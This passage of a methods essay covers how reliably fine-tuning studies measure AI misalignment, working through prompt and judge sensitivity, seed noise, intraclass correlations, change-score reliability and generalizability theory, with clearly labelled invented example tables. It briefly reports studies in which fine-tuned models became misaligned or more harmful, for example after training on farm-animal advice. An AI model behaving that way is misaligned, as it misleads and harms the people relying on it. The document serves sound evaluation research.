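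Prompt wording affects results even when the questions stay the same. Li and Ni tested how reliably a single one of their 32 prompt configurations measures each question's difficulty for a given model. The reliability was at most 0.65 on ARC-Easy and at most 0.62 on three other benchmarks, so at least a third of the measured differences between questions would not reappear under another wording or order of options. On the three other benchmarks, averaging over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to 0.91 or more in nearly all the cases where a single configuration was more than slightly reliable.

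These figures are for single questions, so they matter most to a researcher who wants to know which prompts bring out a behaviour. An average over thousands of questions is much steadier, but a change in wording can shift the results on every question at once, and adding more questions doesn't remove that shift. Adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Easy by 10 to 51 points, depending on which of four instruction wordings came before them.

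Scoring adds further variation. Gupta and colleagues rescored a fixed set of replies under different settings, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a reply that scored exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned.

Running a judge twice on the same replies shows its random error, but detecting its consistent preferences requires comparing it with another judge or a human. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of replies the same score the second time, yet its rankings of 100 replies had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

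The cut-off score below which a reply counts as misaligned tends to change the size of an effect more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 75 comparisons of models before and after further training meant to make their answers more consistent. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100, and replies below 30 counted as misaligned. Misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 points when the cut-off was 20 instead, and by 6.7 points when it was 40. It fell in 98.7% of the comparisons at the lower cut-off and in 96.0% at the higher one.

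In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on acceptable advice about choosing farm animals by sex, then asked them about gender equality among people. Misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The increase remained when they moved the cut-off.

A large effect can survive a poor choice of judge or cut-off, but one of 3 or 4 points may not. Predictors of alignment generalization also have to rank many effects, not just get the direction of each one right. A new cut-off that multiplied every effect by four would leave the ranking unchanged, but one that enlarged the effects for mild misbehaviour more than those for severe misbehaviour would change the ranking and therefore a predictor's score.

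### One seed for each of 104 models

EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, measures noise from prompts, sampling and judges very well, using 3,202 evaluation items, ten replies to each open-ended prompt and two judges from different model families. But its 104 fine-tuned models had only one seed each, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds.

To calculate error bars, Domingues and colleagues resampled the items at random 300 times, with repeats allowed, recalculated all the scores each time, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. These ranges are very narrow. Gemma-3-12B, for example, has an average susceptibility of 0.220, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, with a range of 0.213 to 0.225. That range overlaps with the range for Gemma-3-4B, which averages 0.217, but every other pair of neighbours in the ranking appears clearly separated.

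These ranges show how much the scores would vary with other questions of the same kind. As Domingues and colleagues stress, they don't account for variation between training seeds. They also don't account for changes in the fine-tuning settings, the version of each dataset or the pair of judges.

Each model's score averages 13 datasets, so if the seed moves each result independently with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two models has a standard error of *s* × √(2/13), or about 0.39*s*. Qwen3-8B leads Gemma-3-12B by 0.016, so an *s* of just 0.02 would make their order uncertain. Ministral-3-14B leads Llama-3.3-70B by 0.259, which would take an *s* of about 0.34 to put in doubt. The top of the ranking is probably safe, but the order in the middle could easily change with another seed.

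Results for single behaviours are more sensitive to noise because they don't average over datasets. Domingues and colleagues report that pairs of models with the same overall misalignment rate typically differ by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differ most. They compare this with a "measurement floor" of 0.07, found by scoring one model on different samples of items. The floor excludes seed noise, so some of the remaining difference could come from training randomness.

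Retraining all 104 models would take a lot of compute, but retraining one model with a second seed on all 13 datasets would take only 13 more runs. If seed noise is similar across the datasets, the 13 pairs of runs would narrow its standard deviation to between about 0.7 and 1.6 times the estimate.

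## Estimating the reliability of a fine-tuning effect

With several training runs per dataset, a researcher can estimate the reliability of the measured effects in four steps:

1. choose the units, the things whose differences matter;
2. repeat the measurement for every unit with new replicates;
3. compare the differences between units with the disagreement within them;
4. put an interval on the result.

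The method comes from psychology, where the units are usually people and the replicates are tests or raters. Fine-tuning effects need extra care because each one is a difference between two measurements.

### Choosing the units

Reliability depends on how widely the true effects are spread, so the choice of units can change it a great deal. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models, which differed only in their pretraining seed, to answer questions about the positions of cities. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task and tested whether it could handle combinations of cities missing from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

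Fine-tuning some of the models many times with different seeds showed how much the seed contributed to the variance. Here the pretrained models are the units and the fine-tuning seeds are the replicates. For seven models chosen to cover the range from bad to excellent, with 14 seeds each, differences between models accounted for 89.9% of the variance. For 43 models chosen at random, with ten seeds each, the share was 73.6%. The share was higher for the hand-picked models because they included both extremes, which widened the spread between models.

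The same thing would happen to a researcher who measured seed noise only on the most dramatic training sets. If the claim is about typical datasets, the units should be a random sample of them.

### Correlating two halves

Suppose a researcher trains on each dataset twice, with different seeds. Write τ² for the variance of the true effects across datasets and σ² for the variance that the seed adds. The two runs on a dataset share its true effect but have independent errors, so the covariance between the runs is τ². Each run's effects have a variance of τ² + σ². The correlation between the two sets of results is therefore

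τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which is exactly the reliability of a single run. With a true variance of 0.010 and a seed variance of 0.006, it is 0.010 / 0.016 = 0.625.

Averaging *K* runs divides the seed variance by *K* and leaves the true variance alone. If ρ is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/*K*) = *K*ρ / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For three seeds it gives 1.875 / 2.25 = 0.833, the same as 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.002). Researchers can also use it to choose the number of seeds. In this example, five seeds would give a reliability of 0.893, so a researcher who wants at least 0.9 needs six.

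A split-half correlation uses the same idea when there are more than two runs per unit. The researcher divides the runs into two halves, averages each half and correlates the averages across units. That correlation, *r*, is the reliability of only half the runs, so the Spearman–Brown formula with *K* = 2 converts it to the reliability of all the runs, 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) applied this method to 18 further-trained versions of two small maths models. For each problem that the original model rarely solved, the effect was the change in the share of correct answers. Duan split the runs into two equal groups in every possible way, averaged the correlations between the groups' effects across problems, and applied the formula. Among runs from unrelated developers, the average gain had a reliability of about 0.79 for one original model and 0.81 for the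 other. These runs differed in training data and algorithm as well as seed, so the replicates in this estimate are whole training recipes.

### What a split can't detect

Two halves disagree only about things that differ between them. Anything they share counts as signal, even if it is noise for the claim.

| What differs between the halves | Noise that the split detects | Noise that it misses |
|---|---|---|
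| Sampled replies to the same prompts, one trained model per dataset | sampled replies | prompts, seed, dataset version, judge |
| Prompts, one trained model per dataset | sampled replies, prompts | seed, dataset version, judge |
| Seeds, same prompts | sampled replies, seed | prompts, dataset version, judge |
| Seeds and prompts | sampled replies, prompts, seed | dataset version, judge |

Splitting one trained model's prompts in half, as in the second row, needs no extra training, but it gives no information about variation between seeds because both halves describe the same model, however the prompts are divided. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with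 another.

The running example shows the size of the mistake. If the choice of prompts adds a variance of 0.001 to each effect on the full test, it adds 0.002 on half of the test. The seed's contribution is the same in both halves, so their correlation is 0.016 / 0.018 = 0.89, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.94. If someone retrained the models and chose new prompts, the reliability would be only 0.010 / 0.017 = 0.59.

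Duan's results show a similar gap in real models. Sampling noise made up 5% and 7% of the variance in a single run's gains for the two original models, so two batches of answers from the same run would agree closely. But only 28% and 36% of that variance was shared across runs, and the rest was specific to one run.

The word "seed" can be misleading. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, uses 20 seeds to check that its results are stable. Those seeds generate new test conversations for the same models, so the check, like the prompt splits, measures stability across test inputs and provides no evidence about how much the results would vary with retraining.

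### Using all the runs at once

Three runs per dataset give three possible pairs to correlate, with no obvious reason to prefer one. The intraclass correlation uses all three pairs together. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six versions. The simplest, the one-way version, treats the runs on each dataset as interchangeable and suits a study in which every run has its own seed.

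Here are invented results for six training sets and 18 seeds. Each number is the increase in the share of misaligned replies.

| Training set | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Squared deviations from the mean, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.0078 |
| Financial advice | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.0158 |
| Insecure code | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.0222 |
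| Sports advice | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.0042 |
| Legal advice | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.0098 |
| Flattery | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0122 |

The within-unit mean square, MSW, measures how much results vary between runs on the same training set. It is the sum of the last column, 0.0720, divided by the degrees of freedom. The three deviations in each row must sum to zero, so only two are free to vary, which gives 12 degrees of freedom across all rows. MSW is therefore 0.0720 / 12 = 0.006.

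The between-unit mean square, MSB, measures how much the training sets differ. The overall mean is 0.20, and the six row means differ from it by 0.14, 0.10, 0.02, −0.02, −0.10 and −0.14. The squares of these differences sum to 0.0600. Dividing by the five degrees of freedom gives a variance of 0.012 for the row means. MSB is this variance times the three runs per set, or 0.036.

The variance of the row means is larger than the true variance because each mean still contains a third of the seed variance. Multiplying by three gives an expected MSB of 3τ² + σ², while the expected MSW is just σ². The estimated true variance is thus (0.036 − 0.006) / 3 = 0.010, and the reliabilities are

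- one run: (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*K* − 1)MSW) = 0.030 / 0.048 = 0.625;
- mean of three runs: 1 − MSW/MSB = 1 − 0.006 / 0.036 = 0.833.

These match the earlier figures because the table was built to have the same two variances. Correlating the runs in pairs would have given 0.65, 0.50 or 0.59, depending on the pair.

The reliability to report depends on how the published effects were measured. If a study averages three seeds, the reliability of the three-seed average applies. If it trained most models once and repeated only a few to estimate the noise, the reliability of a single run applies.

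The one-way formula can underestimate reliability when the same replicates apply to every unit, for example when three judge models score all the fine-tuned models. A strict judge lowers every model's score, and the formula counts this shift as noise even though it doesn't change the ranking. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges who differ greatly in strictness rate the same six targets. The reliability of a single rating is 0.17 with the one-way formula and 0.71 with the version that removes each judge's average. Shrout and Fleiss recommend removing the averages for a study of correlations based on one fixed set of judges. Reusing the same few seeds for every dataset could cause a similar shift, which is a good reason to draw new seeds for each dataset or to estimate the shift separately, as one does with several facets.

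### An interval for the reliability

An estimate of 0.625 from 18 runs sounds more precise than it is. The usual confidence interval starts from the ratio MSB/MSW, here 0.036 / 0.006 = 6. If the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, this ratio equals the ratio of the two expected mean squares multiplied by a random factor that follows an F distribution. This distribution describes how the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance varies by chance. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom of each estimate, here 5 and 12.

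That factor lies between 0.153 and 3.89 in 95% of studies of this size. Dividing 6 by each limit gives a range of 1.54 to 39.1 for the true ratio, φ. The reliability of one run is (φ − 1) / (φ + *K* − 1), and that of the mean of *K* runs is 1 − 1/φ. The 95% interval is therefore 0.15 to 0.93 for one run and 0.35 to 0.97 for the mean of three. These intervals are too wide to tell whether seed noise hides most differences between training sets or hardly matters.

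The next table shows the interval for other designs if the single-run estimate were again 0.625.

| Training sets | Seeds per set | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | −0.16 to 0.94 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 0.44 to 0.76 |

With 120 runs, training twenty seeds on each of six training sets would measure the seed variance very well but give only a rough estimate of how much training sets differ. Spreading the same runs over many sets, with two or three seeds each, is much better.

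One of these intervals extends below zero, and the estimate itself can also be negative. Although a share of variance can't be negative, the calculation subtracts MSW from MSB, and MSW can be larger by chance. With six training sets and three seeds, this happens 54% of the time if the true reliability of a single run is zero, 40% if it is 0.1, and 3% if it is 0.625. Li and Ni found reliabilities as low as −0.06 for two-seed averages of how hard an image classifier finds its training examples, even with about 500 examples in each group. A negative estimate means that the study found no differences between units beyond the noise. It should be reported unchanged, because rounding negative values up to zero biases the average of several estimates upwards. Corrections that divide by the reliability can't be used when the estimate is negative.

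The F interval also relies on assumptions that fine-tuning can easily break, such as that the seed matters equally for every unit. In Yang and Park's experiment, one good model stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 across 14 fine-tuning seeds, while a model near the threshold for generalizing ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. A single reliability averages over both kinds of model and describes neither well. When Li and Ni simulated noise that changed strongly with the score, upper limits designed to hold 90% of the time held only 79% to 84%, while limits from resampling the units held 87%.

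An F interval also assumes that the units are independent. The 49 × 66 = 3,234 cells in the generalization matrix of Liu and colleagues are not, because each row comes from one trained model. An F interval that ignored this would be far too narrow. Resampling whole rows at least keeps each model's cells together.

### When the score is a change

In the example with six training sets, subtracting the starting score doesn't affect reliability. All six start from the same model, so the same number is subtracted from every final score. But if the units are behaviours, maths problems or base models, each has its own starting score with its own error.

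Let *X* be the score before training and *Y* the score after it, with reliabilities ρX and ρY and a correlation of *r* across units. Suppose that both have a variance of *v*. The variance of the difference is

*v* + *v* − 2*rv* = 2*v*(1 − *r*).

The true scores have variances of ρX*v* and ρY*v*. If the errors before and after training are independent, they add nothing to the covariance, so the true scores also have a covariance of *rv*. The true variance of the difference is then (ρX + ρY − 2*r*)*v*. Dividing it by the total variance gives the reliability of the difference:

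((ρX + ρY)/2 − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common, which is nearly all signal, but keeps the errors of both. The difference would have a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation were 0.5, and zero if it were 0.9.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the assumption of equal variances. If training doubled the standard deviation of the scores, the same reliabilities and correlation would give 0.72. If the original model never misbehaves, its score is zero for every behaviour, so the difference is exactly as reliable as the score after training. Emergent misalignment is close to this favourable case, but a change in values that the original model already holds to varying degrees is not.

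On Duan's maths problems, accuracy after training had a reliability of about 0.86 for one original model and 0.92 for the other, but the gains, measured with independent baselines, had reliabilities of only 0.64 and 0.71. A study that predicts final scores can therefore look more successful than one that predicts changes simply because its target is less noisy.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether change scores are reliable enough to be worth calculating. In *Unreliability of difference scores* (1975), Overall and Woodward argued that rejecting change scores as too unreliable leads to a paradox in experiments that compare treatments. In *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance* (1976), they added that the power to detect an effect rises steadily as the reliability of the change scores falls, and is greatest when reliability is zero.

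Suppose fine-tuning makes a model exactly 20 points more likely to comply with a request on each of 30 behaviours, and each measured change has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. All the differences between the measured changes are noise, so the reliability is zero. Yet the average change has a standard error of only 0.9 points, so the effect is clear. If the true changes instead varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability would rise to 0.8, but the standard error of the average would also rise, to 2.0 points.

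In 1983, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. The differences can be measured well when units truly change by different amounts. Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether reliability is the right standard for measuring change at all. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, accepted that the familiar formulas don't properly reflect how precisely a study measures change.

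Reliability can be low because fine-tuning changed every behaviour by about the same amount. A developer who only wants to know whether a dataset makes a model more compliant can ignore low reliability in that case, but it matters to a researcher who wants to predict which behaviours change most, because there are no real differences to rank. It therefore helps to report the average effect and its standard error next to the reliability.

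A researcher with several complete replicates does not need the formula. They can calculate the change in each replicate and apply the intraclass correlation to the changes. *Estimating Difference-Score Reliability in Pretest–Posttest Settings*, a simulation study of psychological tests, supports a similarly direct approach. In its simulations, estimates based on single test items were less biased and more precise than those from the traditional formula. But the direct method works only if the replicates are separate, and a common shortcut breaks this condition.

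### One baseline in every replicate

The shortcut is to measure the original model once and subtract its score from every fine-tuned model's score. If the units are behaviours and the original model's score on one of them is 0.05 too low by chance, every run's measured change on that behaviour will be 0.05 too high. Because all the runs share this error, the intraclass correlation includes it in the signal.

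Take the same true variance of 0.010 and seed variance of 0.006, and let the baseline add an error variance of 0.004. (This is the sampling variance of a 20% rate measured on 40 replies.)

| | Apparent reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.014 / 0.020 = 0.70 | 0.010 / 0.020 = 0.50 |
| Mean of three runs | 0.014 / 0.016 = 0.88 | 0.010 / 0.016 = 0.63 |
| Mean of very many runs | 1.00 | 0.010 / 0.014 = 0.71 |

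As more models are trained, the apparent reliability approaches 1, but the actual reliability can't exceed 0.71 without a more precise baseline measurement. Even if training affected every behaviour equally, so that the true variance was zero, a single run would have an apparent reliability of 0.004 / 0.010 = 0.40.

Using a separate baseline sample for each run solves the problem, and it need not require any extra replies. With three runs, the researcher can divide the original model's replies into three equal parts and subtract a different part from each run. Each baseline is noisier, with an error variance of 0.012, but the three errors are independent. The mean of three changes has a reliability of 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.018/3) = 0.63, and the intraclass correlation now estimates that figure correctly. The effects averaged over the three runs stay the same, because the three parts average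 to the full baseline. If the prompts count as noise too, each part needs its own prompts.

Duan checked for shared baseline error in both models. For the first, he divided the original model's answers into separate sets, and for the second, he sampled 64 new answers per problem. The reliability of the average gain fell from about 0.79 to 0.64 in the first model and from 0.81 to 0.71 in the second. Some of the drop may have occurred because the separate baselines used fewer answers and were noisier. Still, the runs agreed well enough to show that much of the original agreement was real.

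### Dividing by the room left to move

Liu and colleagues' two-part formula divides a loss by the starting adherence *a* and a gain by 1 − *a*, which rescales the noise along with the change. The table shows how far the reported score moves if true adherence has not changed but the second measurement is off by one standard error, assuming 340 scenarios that each score 0 or 1.

| Starting adherence | Standard error of the second measurement | Reported score if the error is upward | Reported score if the error is downward |
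|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.38 | −0.01 |

The raw noise is smallest near 0 and 1, but near 1 the divisor (1 minus the baseline) shrinks faster than the noise. The divisor is also an estimate. If true adherence rises from 0.97 to 0.985, the score should be 0.015 / 0.03 = 0.50. Measuring the baseline as 0.96 would give 0.63, and measuring it as 0.98 would give 0.25.

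How much this matters depends on the statistic and on how many values start near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues compared rescaled scores with plain differences for one of their Qwen matrices and found a Spearman correlation of 0.97, so rescaling hardly changes the order of the cells in that matrix. Both versions contain the same measurement errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the order is reliable.

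Mean squares are much more sensitive to extreme values than ranks. The older formula ranked the cells almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but its outlier of −6.20 adds as much to a sum of squares as about 270 cells of average size (0.38 off the diagonal), so it could dominate an intraclass correlation. A researcher who plans to use Spearman correlations can avoid this by converting each replicate to ranks before estimating reliability. They can also repeat the estimate with plain differences to see how much the division affects it.

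## Splitting the variance across seeds, prompts, datasets and models

An intraclass correlation puts everything that differs between repeats into one error term. If a researcher repeats an experiment with a new seed, dataset and prompts, and the results disagree, the correlation doesn't show which change was responsible. This matters for planning because testing new prompts takes almost no compute compared with a new training run.

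Generalizability theory splits measurement error by source. The psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced it in 1963 with Rajaratnam and Gleser. They treated reliability as how well one observation represents all the others that a researcher would have accepted in its place. Their 1972 book with Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, describes the score behind a decision as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). The average over all the acceptable scores is the universe score, which replaces the true score of the older theory.

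An analysis begins with a G study (G for generalizability), in which the researcher varies several facets and estimates how much variance comes from each. In a D study (D for decision), the researcher then uses those estimates to calculate how reliable other designs would be, without collecting new data.

### An effect as a sum of terms

Suppose a researcher wants to know which kinds of training affect a model's honesty most. They fine-tune models on many traits, such as brevity or caution, and measure the change in honesty each time. A judge scores replies from 0 to 100, so the effects are in points. The units are the trained traits. A single measurement involves one trait, base model, dataset version, seed and prompt, and the theory writes it as a sum:

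effect = overall mean + trait + model + prompt + model × prompt + trait × model + trait × prompt + dataset version + seed + residual.

Every term after the mean is a deviation from the value expected from the other terms. The trait term is this trait's average effect minus the average for all traits. The trait × model term is the extra effect that this trait has in this model, an interaction like those in a generalization matrix. The residual contains a trained model's idiosyncratic reactions to individual prompts and the randomness of its sampled replies.

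If the terms are uncorrelated, the total variance is the sum of their variances, which are called variance components. The components below are invented for illustration and are in squared points, with standard deviations in points next to them.

| Source | Component | Standard deviation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trait | 40 | 6.3 | traits really differ in their average effect |
| Trait × model | 10 | 3.2 | traits rank differently in different base models |
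| Dataset version within trait | 20 | 4.5 | two datasets for one trait have different effects |
| Trait × prompt | 15 | 3.9 | some prompts bring out the effect of some traits |
| Seed within run | 30 | 5.5 | retraining on the same data changes the result |
| Residual | 60 | 7.7 | reactions to single prompts, sampled replies |

The table omits the model, prompt and model × prompt terms because they shift all traits' scores by the same amount and so don't change the ranking. They matter only for claims about score levels.

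### Crossed and nested facets

A facet is crossed with the units if every unit is measured at every level of the facet. For example, prompts are crossed with traits when the researcher gives the same 50 prompts to every fine-tuned model. A prompt that makes every model look dishonest then lowers all the scores equally.

A facet is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Datasets are nested in traits, for example, when a brevity dataset is used to score only brevity. Seeds are nested in training runs. Two runs may both use seed 42, but it shuffles a different dataset in each, so the shared number need not give the runs anything in common.

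If a researcher trains each base model only once on each dataset version, the seed's effect can't be separated from the interaction between model and dataset version. Telling them apart takes repeated training runs for each pair. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* uses five runs per pair. When the models always give their most likely answer, differences among the five runs come from training alone.

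A single seed controls several random choices. Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds, separated each one's starting weights from its data order, and pretrained a model with each of the 90 new combinations. The best two models scored 0.36 and 0.35 after fine-tuning. The two original seeds combined in the first had scored 0.30 and 0.25, and those combined in the second had scored 0.13 and 0.30. Picking the best two of 90 favours lucky results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, they suggest that a good outcome can depend on a particular pairing of weights and data order. If so, fixing only one of the two wouldn't make the results predictable.

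### Getting the components from data

The classical method compares mean squares, as the intraclass correlation does, but at more levels. Imagine a pilot with ten traits, two dataset versions per trait and two seeds per version, so 40 training runs, all on one base model and tested on the same 50 prompts. With the illustrative components, the researcher should expect these mean squares:

| Differences between | Expected mean square | Value |
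|---|---|---|
| seeds for the same version | seed + residual / 50 | 30 + 1.2 = 31.2 |
| versions for the same trait | line above + 2 × version | 31.2 + 40 = 71.2 |
| traits | line above + 4 × trait | 71.2 + 201.2 = 272.4 |

Each multiplier is the number of runs behind an average, which is two for a version and four for a trait. In a real pilot, the researcher knows only the mean squares and works backwards to the components. The version component is (71.2 − 31.2) / 2 = 20, which matches its true value. The trait component comes out as (272.4 − 71.2) / 4 = 50.3, but its true value is 40.

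The other 10.3 comes from the two interactions. With only one base model, the researcher can't separate a trait's general effect from its effect in that model, so the whole trait × model component of 10 counts as signal. The trait × prompt component adds 15 / 50 = 0.3, because all the runs share the same prompts. The researcher would calculate a reliability of 50.3 / 101.5 = 0.50 for a single run. For a claim about models and prompts in general, the correct figure is 0.39. Training a second base model on the same datasets would let the researcher separate the trait component from the trait × model component.

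Mean squares give simple estimates of the variance components only when the design is complete. If some runs crash, researchers usually switch to restricted maximum likelihood (REML). REML corrects for a bias in ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the components that make the observed data most probable but treats the estimated means as exact. This makes the components slightly too small, just as dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 does for an ordinary variance.

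Kishore applied both REML and the analysis of mean squares to a complete set of simulated ratings and got the same components to three decimals. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed none of the REML estimates by more than 0.001. The analysis of mean squares can waste data when some are missing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the safety of language models across benchmarks and across scaffolds, the software through which a model works. Because there was no data for Gemini 3 Pro on the sycophancy benchmark, its analysis of mean squares left out that model, and only five remained.

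### Rankings need one coefficient, levels another

The relative generalizability coefficient is the reliability of a ranking. Its error includes only terms that can change the order of the traits, each divided by the number of levels in the average:

relative error = trait × model / models + version / versions + trait × prompt / prompts + seed / runs + residual / (runs × prompts).

The coefficient is the trait component divided by the sum of the trait component and this error. With one run and 50 prompts, the error is 10 + 20 + 0.3 + 30 + 1.2 = 61.5, so the coefficient is 40 / 101.5 = 0.39.

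The absolute coefficient, also called the index of dependability, is for claims about levels. Its error also includes the terms that shift all traits together. Suppose the variance components are 20 for model, 25 for prompt and 5 for model × prompt. With one model and 50 prompts, these terms add 20 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 20.6 to the error, which raises it to 82.1 and lowers the coefficient to 0.33.

Some claims are about a ranking, such as "caution training harms honesty more than brevity training" or a correlation between predicted and measured effects across traits. Others are about a level, such as "caution training lowers honesty by at least 10 points." Forecasts of whether a failure will appear usually need the absolute coefficient too, because they depend on a threshold above which the behaviour counts as a failure.

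If one team measured the effect of caution training on a Llama model and another measured the effect of brevity training on a Qwen model with different prompts, the model and prompt terms don't cancel when we compare their papers. The absolute error then applies even to ranking the two effects.

Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, warns that either coefficient almost always needs error variances alongside it. The size of the error in points can't be read from 0.39 or 0.33 alone. The absolute error variance of 82.1 means that the effect measured in a single run typically misses the universe score by √82.1, or about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect a 40-point rise in dishonesty, but not a 5-point rise.

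### What each kind of repeat buys

With the same components, one can compare designs before training anything.

| Design for each trait | Training runs | Prompts | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| One run, more prompts | 1 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Three seeds on one dataset | 3 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Three dataset versions, one seed each | 3 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
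| Three dataset versions, each on two base models | 6 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, because prompts contribute only 1.5 of its 61.5 units. Three runs that each use a new dataset reduce it more than three runs on one dataset, because each new dataset also comes with a new seed, so the runs average out both dataset and seed variation. The only extra work is writing the additional data.

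The Spearman–Brown formula would have predicted a reliability of 0.66 for three seeds, but it was actually 0.50. The formula assumes that each repeat draws every source of error afresh, whereas a new seed keeps the same dataset and base model. Brennan shows the same failure with real data from a Californian science test. With five tasks and one rater, the relative coefficient was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for two raters, but the actual figure was 0.72. Doubling the number of tasks instead did raise it to 0.82. Adding raters could not average out the large variation in students' results from task to task.

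Every facet that a researcher doesn't vary therefore limits reliability. In the example, reliability would be 0.40 with one run, even with infinitely many prompts, and 0.57 with one dataset, even with infinitely many seeds. With one base model and 50 prompts, it would stay just under 0.80 even with infinitely many datasets and seeds.

The best use of a run is usually to change everything at once. Three runs, each on a different base model with its own dataset version, give 0.66, compared with 0.59 when they share a model. (All traits must use the same three models, or the model term no longer cancels.) To reach 0.80 with 50 prompts and a new dataset for every run, each trait needs:

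| Base models | Runs per trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | impossible |
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 |

The main study can change everything from run to run, but some pilot runs must repeat the same dataset and model with a new seed. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell which change caused a disagreement.

Aiming much higher soon requires many more observations. Brennan points out that with one facet, raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

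### Dividing a budget between runs and prompts

Let a training run cost *C*, and let one prompt, including the reply and the judge's score, cost *c*. The researcher trains *R* models per trait, each with a new dataset and seed, and gives each model *P* prompts. The cost per trait is *R*(*C* + *Pc*).

Write *V* for the variance between runs, here 20 + 30 = 50, and *E* for the residual, here 60. Leaving the two trait interactions aside for now, the error is (*V* + *E*/*P*) / *R*. Multiplying it by the cost makes *R* cancel:

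cost × error = (*V* + *E*/*P*)(*C* + *Pc*) = *VC* + *Ec* + *VPc* + *EC*/*P*.

For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when this product is smallest. Only the last two terms depend on *P*. One grows with *P* and the other shrinks, while their product stays the same, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting *VPc* = *EC*/*P* gives

*P* = √((*E*/*V*) × (*C*/*c*)).

If a run costs $20 and a prompt costs one cent, the best number of prompts per run is √(1.2 × 2,000) = 49. The rest of the budget should go into more runs. The number of prompts doesn't have to be exact. Reaching the same error costs 7% more with 10 prompts per run, 5% more with 200 and 19% more with 500.

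The trait × prompt term pushes the number up a little. All the runs share the same prompts, so extra runs don't reduce it, and its effect is roughly to add 15 to *E* for every run. With three runs per trait, the best number rises to about 65. (The trait × model term depends only on the number of models, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

How replies are scored matters more. If each reply counts as either misaligned or not, and a quarter are misaligned, the residual can be as large as 0.25 × 0.75 × 100² = 1,875 squared points. At that value, the formula gives 274 prompts. The table's 50 prompts are therefore not a recommendation for studies that use one yes-or-no reply per prompt.

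Older advice from psychology can mislead here because it assumes that every observation takes the same resources. Shavelson and Webb describe a 1973 rule by Woodward and Joe for two crossed facets, which says that when the residual is small, each facet's number of levels should be proportional to its variance component. With components of 50 for runs and 15 for prompts, following this rule would mean training more than three models for every prompt.

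The same reasoning works for other facets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used a D study to compare 360 designs for a safety benchmark with 141 items. Using three judge models and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the single-judge, single-wording design.

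### Components that come out negative

Estimates of variance components, like those of intraclass correlations, can be negative by chance. In the 40-run pilot, the true version component is 20, but about 9% of such pilots would give a negative estimate if the errors were normally distributed.

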